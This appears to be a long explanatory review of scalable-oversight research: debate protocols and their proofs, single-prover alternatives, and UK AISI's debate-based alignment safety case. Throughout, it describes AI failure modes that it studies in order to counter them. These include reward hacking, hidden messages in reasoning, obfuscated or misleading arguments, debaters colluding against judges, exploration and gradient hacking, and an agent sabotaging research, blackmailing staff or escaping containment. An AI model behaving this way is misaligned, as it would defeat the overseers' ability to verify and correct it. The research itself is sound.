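Legibility has a supporting role in the plan. It falls under what Shah and colleagues call safer design patterns, which make a system easier to oversee but may make it slower or less capable. They do not think these patterns are enough to ensure safety on their own. An agent could explain how it intends to do a task, ask for approval before an expensive purchase or another important action, or handle only narrow tasks with limited resources. The drawback is that people have more to read and approve.

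If an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward depends only on passing the tests, it may learn to write tests that are easy to pass. Google DeepMind researchers instead had an overseer score how useful the tests looked, and they trained the agent so that its reward for the tests did not depend on what happened later. The agent therefore gained nothing by making the tests easy to pass. Shah and colleagues report that this prevented the agent from learning multi-step strategies for exploiting its reward. The method may also prevent useful long-term plans whose value the overseer cannot see in advance.

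This method and OpenAI's legibility training both reward work that an overseer can understand. OpenAI wanted to make finished solutions easy to check, while this method removes the incentive to set up a later trick.

The plan also favours systems that write out their reasoning so a monitor can read it. Shah and colleagues warn that models might learn to hide messages in this text, and that reasoning nobody can read might work better. They share OpenAI's concern about penalising a model for what a monitor finds.

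The team has been wary of dishonest explanations since at least 2024. One member, answering comments on the August summary, thought that rewarding one AI for explaining another would probably produce persuasive but wrong explanations. The member said that anyone who wanted to make neural networks explain themselves should try something in the style of debate or prover-verifier games, and that researchers had hardly tried either. On this view, OpenAI's legibility experiment and debate belong together, because both make it harder for a dishonest explanation to succeed.

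### Whether results on current models carry over

When the team presented the plan on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, one commenter doubted that experiments on current systems could show that debate would work for far more capable ones. Even if lies are easier to refute than to tell today, the commenter did not expect this to last. The objection is serious because nearly all the evidence for debate comes from models whose work people can still check.

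One of the plan's authors replied that the case for debate rests on theory as well as experiments. The aim is to design a game in which honesty is a winning move, and some theorems come close to showing this for particular games. The theorems assume that the debaters are capable enough, but not that they want the truth to come out. The author acknowledged that the behaviour that wins in theory can differ from the behaviour that reinforcement learning produces.

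That reply answers only part of the objection. A theorem can cover debaters of any ability, so it does not depend on extending a trend. But whether training reaches the honest strategy and whether real judges behave as the theorem assumes are still empirical questions. The commenter also thought that RLHF was already failing, while the author thought it was working, and the commenter called this the crux of their disagreement.

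In the plan, Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps without similarly large increases in computing power, research effort or other inputs. The experimental results would therefore have to hold only for the next few increases in scale, not for every future system, and Google DeepMind could test each method again along the way. In the discussion of the 2024 summary, a team member also hoped to keep the gap between debaters and judge fairly small by having each aligned generation of models help oversee the next.

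The commenter on the plan objected that this would leave each new model, at best, as well aligned as the one before. The author thought alignment could improve or worsen from one model to the next. It could improve because a more capable model might be better at finding the situations in which it would misbehave, so developers could train its successor on more of them.

Progress could be approximately continuous and still fast. If AI systems do more of the research, effort could double in weeks instead of years, and capabilities could grow just as quickly. Filan asked how people could keep up with their tests in that case. Albanie replied that developers would have to run checks more and more often, and stop development if they could no longer complete them with enough confidence. When progress was fast, AI researchers would have to do much of this work. He thought it highly plausible that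 progress would stall because nobody could make a strong enough case that continuing was safe.

If the assumption holds, sudden failures are less likely, but gradual ones could still go unnoticed. Researchers need to know the right answer to check whether a debate still leads to the right verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* warns that trusted labels will become harder to collect as models improve, and that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them. Repeated testing therefore answers the objection only while researchers can find questions that are hard for the judge but have answers somebody can confirm.

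### The plan in late 2026

Google DeepMind has not replaced the 2025 plan, and Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommend it as the best statement of the team's overall vision. They also write that things have changed a lot since 2024 and that the team now focuses more on "landing things in production". Their highlights include the team's influence on how the field regards chain-of-thought reasoning. The team has therefore put effort into readable reasoning, which the plan treats as a supporting measure. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a directory entry on the company's safety work, still lists an amplified oversight team and one for automated alignment research.

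The turn towards production fits what Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025. He thought that carrying out safety work within an AI company's competing constraints had become harder than deciding what work to do. A reader of the April plan had similarly written on the Alignment Forum that safety at Google DeepMind depended less on better plans than on whether its leaders would accept moderately costly measures. Amplified oversight may be one of those measures, since Albanie expected its labels to be expensive.

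## Debate protocols with proofs, and the return of the single prover

Google DeepMind supports its case for debate with both theorems and experiments, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also wanted both. *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) describes the team's initial focus as training honest AI systems through scalable oversight, using theory about where training leads and experiments on its results. Much of this theory addresses a problem that appeared when people tried debate themselves.

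### Errors that neither debater can find

The 2018 theory assumed perfect players, so in the prime-counting example Bob always knew which half Alice had miscounted. Real debaters have limited computing power and may not find the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes described debates between people about physics problems in which a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false answer in which neither side could find the mistake.

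Suppose that such an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong. The honest debater knows from other reasoning that the conclusion is false, but every step looks plausible to her. If she picks a step at random for the judge to examine, the judge finds nothing wrong 99% of the time. The judge cannot take her word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument.

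*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses factoring to illustrate the problem. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors, which can be so hard to find that encryption relies on the difficulty. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and states that no range contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to identify which range contains a factor, and then which part of that range. Alice's lie is easy to construct and practically impossible to refute, the reverse of what debate needs. Amplification has the same weakness, since it also splits questions into parts that the model may be unable to answer.

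### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by having one debater, Alice, write out the whole argument so that each step depends on identifiable earlier ones. The other debater, Bob, checks the steps and stops the debate at one he believes is wrong. A person judges only that step, and whoever is right about it wins.

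The name refers to limits on the work of both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power while using only polynomial time, meaning that her effort grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. A rater would read the same small number of sentences whether a legal contract had ten pages or a thousand. The debaters predict what a person would say about the other steps, so only the judge's questions take up human time. After training, the debate runs without people, and the developer trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

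A fixed number can still be large. People's judgements vary, so the researchers also designed a version in which the debaters argue about the probability of each step, and the judge settles a dispute by sampling human judgements of that step. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, reproduce the protocol with its constants. With those constants, the judge would need millions of samples even if an error in the human judgements changed the final result by no more than its own size. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) instead counts the queries the judge needs in the best debate for a given problem. For an input of a million bits, it puts this number at around 20, however complex the problem, but it leaves out the debaters' own work.

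The main limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that someone has to write the full argument. A model that wrote a large program would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A model may also reach a conclusion through a short computation that would be impossibly long to justify in writing to a person. Recursive debate was meant to handle such cases by expanding only the disputed part, but this also lets a dishonest debater hide an error in a part that nobody can check.

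### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the error, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The game proceeds as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for the claim. Alice receives a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
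2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply about the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
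5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the game returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. Alice gains or loses as in step 4, with the person's verdict in place of the random draw.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The rewards grow with each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

In this invented example, eight of 12 studies support a drug, and Alice truthfully claims that most of them do. Bob dishonestly gives her claim a probability of 30%, and she replies that this is too low. The game has one round of splitting, with the studies as subclaims. The weights are 1/16 for the opening reward, 1/4 for the consistency check in step 4, and 1 for the human verdict. The table shows Alice's average reward.

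| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Consistency check | Human verdict | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest throughout | 0.063 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 30% for the claim, honest about the studies | 0.019 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.194 |
| 30% for the claim, 82.5% for each supporting study | 0.019 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.194 |

In the second row, Bob's honest estimates of the studies imply that the claim is certainly true, which contradicts his 30%. Alice gains 1/4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.175. In the third row, he keeps his story consistent by casting doubt on the studies. Two of the eight would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so he claims a 70% chance that two randomly chosen studies are flawed, which gives each study a 17.5% chance of being flawed. Alice picks one, a person confirms that it supports the drug, and she gains 1 − 0.825 = 0.175. Moving the lie to a later round does not help Bob, and he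 does best by being honest from the start.

The same rules protect an honest Bob against an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, but otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing from the false argument, even though Bob hasn't found the error in it.

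### The guarantee and its price

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness and soundness for this game. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable in a sense defined below, earns a minimum average reward against any Bob, however powerful. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so lying lowers her reward. If an honest Alice could meet these conditions on nearly all questions, and training reaches the right equilibrium, in which Bob responds as well as he can to Alice's strategy, then the trained Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Here ε is a tolerance set in advance, and setting it at 1% gives more than 95%. The guarantee is an average over questions, so she may still answer a particular one wrongly.

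In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most δ changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times δ. The example with eight supporting studies out of 12 has ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, one flawed study would overturn the majority, and ρ would be 50. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000.

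Bob can defeat an unstable argument even when it is correct, so the protocol rejects some true answers, but it still protects against false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable where people's judgements are imprecise, since an argument that collapses after one small error deserves suspicion. For mathematics, they suggest that debaters could supply proofs that a computer can check. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, most reasoning in practice includes at least one unstable point, which is a reason to expect trouble outside mathematics too. For example, a model might misread the question and then gather plenty of independent evidence.

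The bound on the computing power Bob needs grows by a factor of about eight with each additional subclaim in a round. For the 12 studies in the example, this growth alone multiplies the bound by about 69 billion, so the theorem is useful only when a claim is split into a few parts. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the correct answers, which nobody would have, so whether ordinary training would find him is an open question.

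The 2025 preprint defined stability in a way that led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are listed as authors on the corrected version of July 2026. By contrast, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had formalised their 2023 paper's main theorem for variable judgements in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

### Replacing estimates with random checks

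*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen, presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to error, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more, and the debate continues from there.

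Suppose Alice claims that eight of 12 studies support the drug when at most six do. At least two of her eight must be false, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. After three rounds of equally stable splitting, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a false statement that a person can reject. Repeating the debate a few hundred times would almost certainly expose the lie, while a full check would mean judging all 12³ = 1,728 statements at the bottom of the tree.

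This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, for every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. Stability therefore seems to be a limit of the whole approach rather than of one design.

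Bob hardly debates in this version. He needs to know how Alice's argument fits together, but not which of her subclaims are false. A weak checker with a list of random numbers could do much of his job, which raises the question of why the protocol includes a second AI system.

### Human judgement as an oracle

These proofs use a second debater because they treat human judgement as an oracle, the computer science term for a source that answers questions but cannot be examined from the inside. They treat it this way because nobody can write down the rule that a person follows when deciding, for example, whether a contract is fair. Other sources, such as search results or laboratory tests, can also be oracles.

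Without an oracle, one prover would be enough in theory, because a single powerful prover can convince a limited verifier of anything in PSPACE, the same large class that debate reaches. But the proof of this theorem works on the program being checked, and it fails when part of that program is a black box. Debate still works with any oracle, so it is said to relativise, unlike the single-prover theorem. UK AISI's researchers have argued that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

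*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the intuition for an earlier proof that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on a million unpredictable oracle answers all being correct, the prover can lie about any one of them, so the verifier has to check them all. With an opponent to point out the false answer, the verifier has to check only that one.

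But the verifier then depends on the opponent. Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth, and Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that developers can count on this. Debate's supporters could reply that they aim to produce a truthful debater through training rather than assume one. Still, two models that cooperated to deceive the judge would defeat the method.

### One prover and random checks

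Chen, Kalai and Xi show that one prover is enough under either of two conditions. The first is that the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose it uses a million human judgements and tolerates errors in 1% of them. If Alice's final answer is false, more than 10,000 of the judgements she reports must be false. A verifier who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of catching a false one. The number of checks needed depends on the tolerance, not on the size of the computation.

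Alice could cheat by waiting to hear which 300 judgements the verifier wants, answering those truthfully and lying about the rest. To prevent this, the protocol makes her first commit to all her answers with a short summary that she cannot later match to a different list. She also has to prove that her conclusion follows from the reported judgements. This part contains no black box once the judgements are written down, so the older single-prover methods work. One version of the protocol is secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work grows with the size of the computation. Another version reduces that work but relies on cryptography.

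The second condition is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a simple algebraic formula whose values at different points constrain one another. The verifier then needs only one query. A database can be rewritten in this form, but there is no obvious way to do the same with a person's judgement, so robustness is the more useful condition for human oversight.

Robustness is closely related to stability. Li and colleagues show that a computation that tolerates errors in 1% of its answers corresponds to an argument with ρ of at most 100. They add that neither framework contains the other, because the single-prover method fixes the whole computation at the start, while debate lets Alice split her claims as she goes.

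Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, propose a third way to use a single prover, in which the oracle adds a digital signature to each answer. A doctor might sign each judgement about a patient's records, so that an AI system could not invent one. The verifier has to trust the signer, but does not need an honest opponent or a robust computation. However, the prover can't predict signatures as it can judgements, so the doctor would have to answer every question that arises in the computation. The method therefore saves the verifier's time but not the expert's.

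### Rewinding the prover

A developer can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, and then restore it to its state before the question, which is impossible with a human witness. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this ability to build a single-prover protocol in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. The verifier restores the prover to the same saved state before each question, so its answer cannot depend on the other questions. The prover therefore has to behave as though it had written down all its answers in advance, and the protocol needs no cryptography to enforce this.

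The protocol again requires a robust computation. After a one-time preparation, the verifier's work depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on how many errors the computation tolerates. The guarantee fails if Alice can store information somewhere that the verifier does not restore. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, which often write files and use outside services.

Guan and colleagues also ran the protocol, using a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. The verifier typically made about 76 queries, even for a computation that used 67 million. It saved time only on computations with more than about seven million queries. At the largest size, it took an eighth as long as running the computation directly.

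### How close this comes to legibility

These protocols return to the arrangement in OpenAI's 2024 experiment, in which one strong model produces work that one weak checker can verify. In both cases, the prover must make its work checkable, and the checker has no AI assistant. UK AISI's list of open problems includes prover-verifier games alongside debate and cites Kirchner and colleagues.

Unlike OpenAI's verifier, a neural network that a new trick might fool, the 2026 protocols have a fixed checking procedure and a proof that it works. But they don't produce readable output as OpenAI's prover did. A person sees only a few isolated questions and may learn little about why the answer is right.

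The robustness condition also excludes the problems OpenAI used. One wrong step in a school mathematics solution can change the answer, and random checks would usually miss the single-step errors that OpenAI's sneaky prover learned to make. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks robust through repetition, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority view. The aim is to keep any single error from deciding the outcome, rather than to make the work easy to follow.

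### Misleading with true statements

All of these guarantees concern whether the final answer is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, object that a debater can give the right answer and still serve a hidden purpose. It usually has many true arguments to choose from, and can also choose their order and framing. For instance, an adviser who correctly recommends a medicine could choose only examples that also make the listener distrust a rival company.

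They show a version of this mathematically in doubly-efficient debate. Alice reports a probability at each step, and the judge must tolerate small deviations because human judgements vary. With the constants in the proof, the tolerance can be about 0.17 percentage points. Alice could therefore report an even chance as 50.1% to hint at one thing and as 49.9% to hint at another. Each hint carries almost no information, but the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and Alice still wins the debate.

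Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for deviations that persist over many rounds. This limits Alice's choices and gives the verifier more work, but it blocks only the strategy they studied. Their theorem measures how much information the debate contains about something outside the question, not whether a person would notice or be misled, so the more worrying claim about framing still needs evidence from people. The objection also applies to a single prover and to legible solutions, because a writer of true statements always has some choice about which to use.

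### What has been tried on real models

These guarantees are theorems, and the protocols have had little practical use. The 2020 debates tested a recursive format with people. Experiments with language models since 2022 have mostly used free-form arguments, without the subclaims, probabilities and rewards that the proofs depend on, so their results don't test the theorems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with prover-estimator debate. Guan and colleagues write that no other protocol that relativises had an implementation they could compare with theirs, and their own test used a digit classifier instead of a language model or a person. The closest large-scale use that Li and colleagues mention is DeepSeek's mathematics training.

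Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend three changes to future experiments. The debaters should have different roles, with one defending a solution and the other assessing it. The assessor should give explicit probabilities, which researchers could obtain by sampling a model several times. Researchers should also update the assessor several times for each update to the defender, so that the defender always faces an opponent that has adapted to its latest strategy. Such experiments could show whether training finds the Bob whose existence the theorem proves.

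They would not solve a problem with the oracle itself. The theorems take human judgement as the standard of truth, or allow for errors that are random or few. UK AISI warns that people often share the same biases and keep them over time. Asking more people would then repeat the mistake, and a debater could win by steering the argument towards a question that people reliably get wrong. UK AISI lists this among the open problems in debate theory.

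## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch based on debate

A proof about debate describes an idealised game, but a developer has to decide whether a particular model is safe for a particular job. UK AISI's researchers have tried to connect the proof to that decision using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated context. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and aviation and other industries where failures are dangerous also use them.

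### When capability tests stop being enough

In 2024, UK AISI wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to argue that they would not cause those harms, whatever their goals. Once a model gains those capabilities, this argument fails, and the developer has to show either that its safeguards would stop the model if it tried to cause harm (a control argument) or that the model would not try (an alignment argument).

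UK AISI published safety case sketches for inability and control arguments before it attempted one for alignment. A sketch sets out what a developer would have to argue and includes guesses about evidence that does not exist yet. The institute thought these guessed details were worth writing down because people find holes more easily in a detailed argument than in a general one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which Marie Davidsen Buhl co-wrote, concluded that developers could already produce rudimentary safety cases but would probably need research breakthroughs for future systems. In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau started from the premise that existing methods were inadequate for scalable oversight even if models never tried to deceive anyone.

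Some people who know the older industries have criticized this approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that research on alignment safety cases has moved far from the practice in those industries, where justifying a finished system is only part of the purpose. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than a case built on tests of a finished model, because its argument is mostly about how the developer trains the system.

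### A research agent that might sabotage its work

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research, including research on alignment. The agent could sabotage the work by faking data, running misleading experiments, or putting false claims and faulty code into a paper. The company might use the results to make its next model safe, so the harm could appear long after the agent had finished.

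The company runs two copies of the system. One answers researchers' questions but cannot run code, and the company monitors the conversations. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. In that period it does one or two weeks of human work. The company then resets the datacentre. Both copies handle only technical questions that don't involve value judgements. Buhl and colleagues work out the argument only for the copy in the datacentre. The other copy would need its own argument, covering risks such as the system manipulating or blackmailing staff.

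The company trains the model through a debate game in which honesty should be the best strategy. The researchers had prover-estimator debate in mind, though they think the argument would also work for other protocols. They define honesty as giving correct answers, which is stricter than the everyday meaning because a sincere mistake also counts as dishonest. Their safety case depends on four claims.

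### Claim 1: the agent has become good at the debate game

The developer must first show that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently. This requires proving that such a pair of debaters exists with a realistic amount of compute, and observing that training has stopped improving the debaters. The hard part is showing that training has stopped at such an equilibrium, rather than at a point where small changes in play no longer help but a large change would.

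Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence on this point. Computers can quickly solve leader-follower games that can be written out in full as a table, but a debate between language models is not such a game. Training might also take far too long, because a model that has learned something from many examples may need an enormous tree of arguments to justify it step by step.

"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" identifies exploration hacking as the most worrying failure. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. Suppose a debater could win with a counterargument that would also reveal something it is hiding from people. If it never uses that counterargument, training never rewards it, and the debater's reward levels off just as it would if the model had nothing left to learn.

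The developer therefore needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. This approach doesn't require anyone to define or detect scheming, because the developer only has to compare the reward a model gets with the reward it could get. The developer could have a trusted model make many attempts and use the best one to estimate how much an untrusted model should have gained from further training. The developer could also freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably was not holding back, although the result could be the same if Bob was holding back too.

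Buhl and colleagues had no robust guarantee and called this a major gap. They strongly expected that a solution would require new methods for examining the inside of a model. Even their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle was "mostly a hunch", and they left the box for its evidence empty. They set aside gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training, by assuming that the system is not extremely superhuman.

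### Claim 2: the game rewards correct answers

Nobody can check the agent's answers directly on the hardest questions, so the second claim compares debate with an imaginary procedure called M. M lists every possible argument and counterargument, and a simulated human judge evaluates every endpoint. If each claim split into ten parts and the argument ran to five levels, M would need 100,000 judgements, while a debate that followed one path would need one. As in the original debate proposal, the result of one well-contested path should indicate the result M would reach.

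The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and obfuscated arguments are the main threat to this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since supplied a proof for prover-estimator debate, but only for stable arguments. This part of the safety case has advanced furthest.

M's own answers are much less certain to be true. Some true conclusions may have no step-by-step defence, perhaps including those that rely on research taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running. A false conclusion with a convincing defence would be more dangerous. For example, Alice might use a term in one sense in the first subclaim and in another sense in the second, and a judge who sees only one of them would not notice the switch. Debates with cross-examination can punish such inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not. M's answers also have to be stable, and the researchers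 left the evidence box for that claim empty too.

M also depends on its judges, and the model could learn to exploit their consistent errors. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. Good results might not carry over to subjects without such answers, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

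Later work gives more reason for caution. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier research that seemed to show that simple oversight methods work. They found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Another problem is that the judge in most debates would be a model trained to predict human verdicts, and it might misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The proposed evidence is a set of tests showing that the judge model is not capable enough to scheme. The alignment argument therefore depends on a capability argument again, this time about a weaker model with a narrower job.

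### Claim 3: the agent stays honest during deployment

A model that was honest in training may stop being honest when it meets new kinds of questions, or may have behaved well only because it was in training. The sketch addresses both risks with online training, which continues while the company uses the model. Debates assess every answer and every action in the datacentre. After a set number of steps, the developer retrains the model on the results, so it faces the same pressure to be truthful as before.

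This claim has the shortest argument of the four, and most of its evidence would concern engineering. The developer would have to show that it retrains often enough and updates all copies of the model. Some basic questions remain open, including what counts as one action when an agent runs code for 12 hours. The agent might also interfere with the training process. The claim fails if a single error can do great harm, because retraining only corrects behaviour that has already occurred.

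### Claim 4: the deployment tolerates some errors

If the first three claims hold, the agent's error rate stays below some limit. The fourth claim is that this is good enough because the setting is low-stakes, Paul Christiano's term for situations where a few decisions can do only a little damage. If one decision can do at most ρ damage, and the model makes k decisions before the developer retrains it, then ρ × k must be small compared with everything at stake.

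Under a perfect reward, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than:

ρ × k × √T

Making a hundred times as many decisions then raises this limit only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls. If the model still makes mistakes in a share ε′ of its decisions when it plays the debate game about as well as it can, the limit gains a second term, ρ × ε′ × T, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

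Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is the worst action available to the agent, as if a skilled adversary had chosen it. The developer then has to show that serious sabotage would take at least Z bad actions and that the agent cannot take that many in one run.

The following example uses invented numbers. The agent makes errors in 0.1% of its actions and takes 1,000 actions per run, so it averages one error per run. Assuming errors occur independently, the table gives the chance that a run contains enough errors to cause serious harm.

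| Errors needed for serious harm | Chance in one run | Chance of at least one such run in 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 31% |
| 1 | 63% | almost certain |

The error rate is the same in every row, but it is harmless when sabotage takes ten errors and far too high when it takes one. To reduce the chance in the last row to 1% for a single run, the developer would need an error rate about a hundred times lower.

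The example also shows how heavily the safety case relies on errors being independent. An agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and made ten errors in the tenth would have the same average error rate of 0.1%. The safety case therefore needs a limit that holds within each run. The company also has to stop the agent from coordinating between runs, which is why it resets the datacentre. But the agent might interfere with the reset, and copies of the same model might arrive at the same plan without communicating because they reason alike.

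To make research sabotage harder, the developer also trains a version of the model to look for false claims in the finished paper, holds several debates about it, and uses the paper only if it passes them all. If each debate independently let a false paper through 20% of the time, five debates would let through about 0.03%. But if the judges shared a blind spot, all five could fail for the same reason. The check may also miss a paper that misleads with true statements, the problem Holland and colleagues raised.

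The evidence for this claim would come mainly from experts working through how the agent could cause harm. Buhl and colleagues identify three routes, but work out only the first: false papers, malicious code hidden in the output, and escape from the datacentre. Online training could also make the agent more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer actions than the experts assumed.

Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. They suggest that a developer could hold debates on several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. This would help preserve the error limit, but a single catastrophic error would still be unacceptable. They start with low-stakes settings mainly because carefully contained early systems might do the research needed to make later ones safe.

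### The research agenda of May 2025

UK AISI's alignment team published its research agenda in the same week. The team planned to break alignment proposals into safety case sketches, identify the gaps, and interest specialists in fields such as complexity theory and game theory in filling them. Many of these problems are independent, so UK AISI thought ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only the problems already stated.

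The team started with honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous. It also considered honesty easier to define than other parts of alignment. The team wanted evidence in the form of what it called asymptotic guarantees, proofs that a training process will meet a specification given enough good data, computing power and time. It thought experiments on current models might be too weak on their own and full mathematical verification of a model might be too hard. Such a guarantee would still allow a small share of failures, and the team warned that an advanced model might choose where those failures occurred.

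The practical problems on the list show how little of the case anyone had tested. They include running prover-estimator debate with people or current models, and checking whether obfuscated arguments occur in debates between AI systems and whether small changes to the inputs overturn the result. Another is to train models to hack exploration so that researchers can test countermeasures. The team also noted that honesty would not be enough for automated alignment research, since an AI doing the research could be honest and still be wrong.

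### Consistent mistakes by human judges

A week later Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to handle systematic mistakes by human judges. He assumed that the judges are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may mark up to that share of questions as untrustworthy and replace the judge's answers to them with any he chooses, and Alice can win only if her argument still holds after these changes.

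Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on 100 of them. If Alice's case depends on three answers, Bob can overrule all three and she loses, even if the judge was right. If her case uses 500 answers and any 300 would be enough, she wins because Bob can remove only 100. The protocol therefore accepts only arguments that would hold no matter where the human errors were.

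To stop Bob from inventing objections during the debate, the protocol saves a copy of him, called Cliff, at the start and asks Cliff which questions to reject. A sample of ordinary questions shows whether Cliff rejects too many. Irving acknowledged that ordinary questions may not be representative, since people could be right about nearly all of them and still be wrong about nearly all the strange questions that trained debaters steer them towards. He also could not say what would happen when the debaters had limited computing power.

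In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. He also suspected that Bob would win too easily, because the questions that matter to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all questions. The example above has this problem, since few real arguments draw on hundreds of interchangeable answers. Irving replied that larger and better-qualified teams could sometimes supply more accurate answers for comparison. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option, which bases the limit on usefulness rather than safety, "isn't amazing". Neither option addresses Dai's objection about narrow disputes.

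UK AISI kept working on the problem, and later made human judgement in scalable oversight a topic in its call for outside research.

### Objections to the sketch and the replies

Dai raised a broader version of his concern in a comment on the forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. He worried that debaters might ask judges questions unlike any they had considered. People handle such questions through philosophical reasoning, which is slow and often goes wrong, and he thought a debater could exploit this as users exploit a chatbot with unusual prompts. Irving broadly agreed. He hoped for protocols that would report uncertainty when a question was too unlike the ones people answer well. He compared this to Newtonian physics, whose tested range physicists knew long before they had a better theory. A system that declined questions outside the tested range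 would be less useful, he argued, but could still be safe. Dai answered that nobody can draw such a boundary for philosophical theories, and that adversaries would look for the places where those theories fail. Irving conceded that the approach would not work if success depended on having the better theory, for example in a contest between AI systems.

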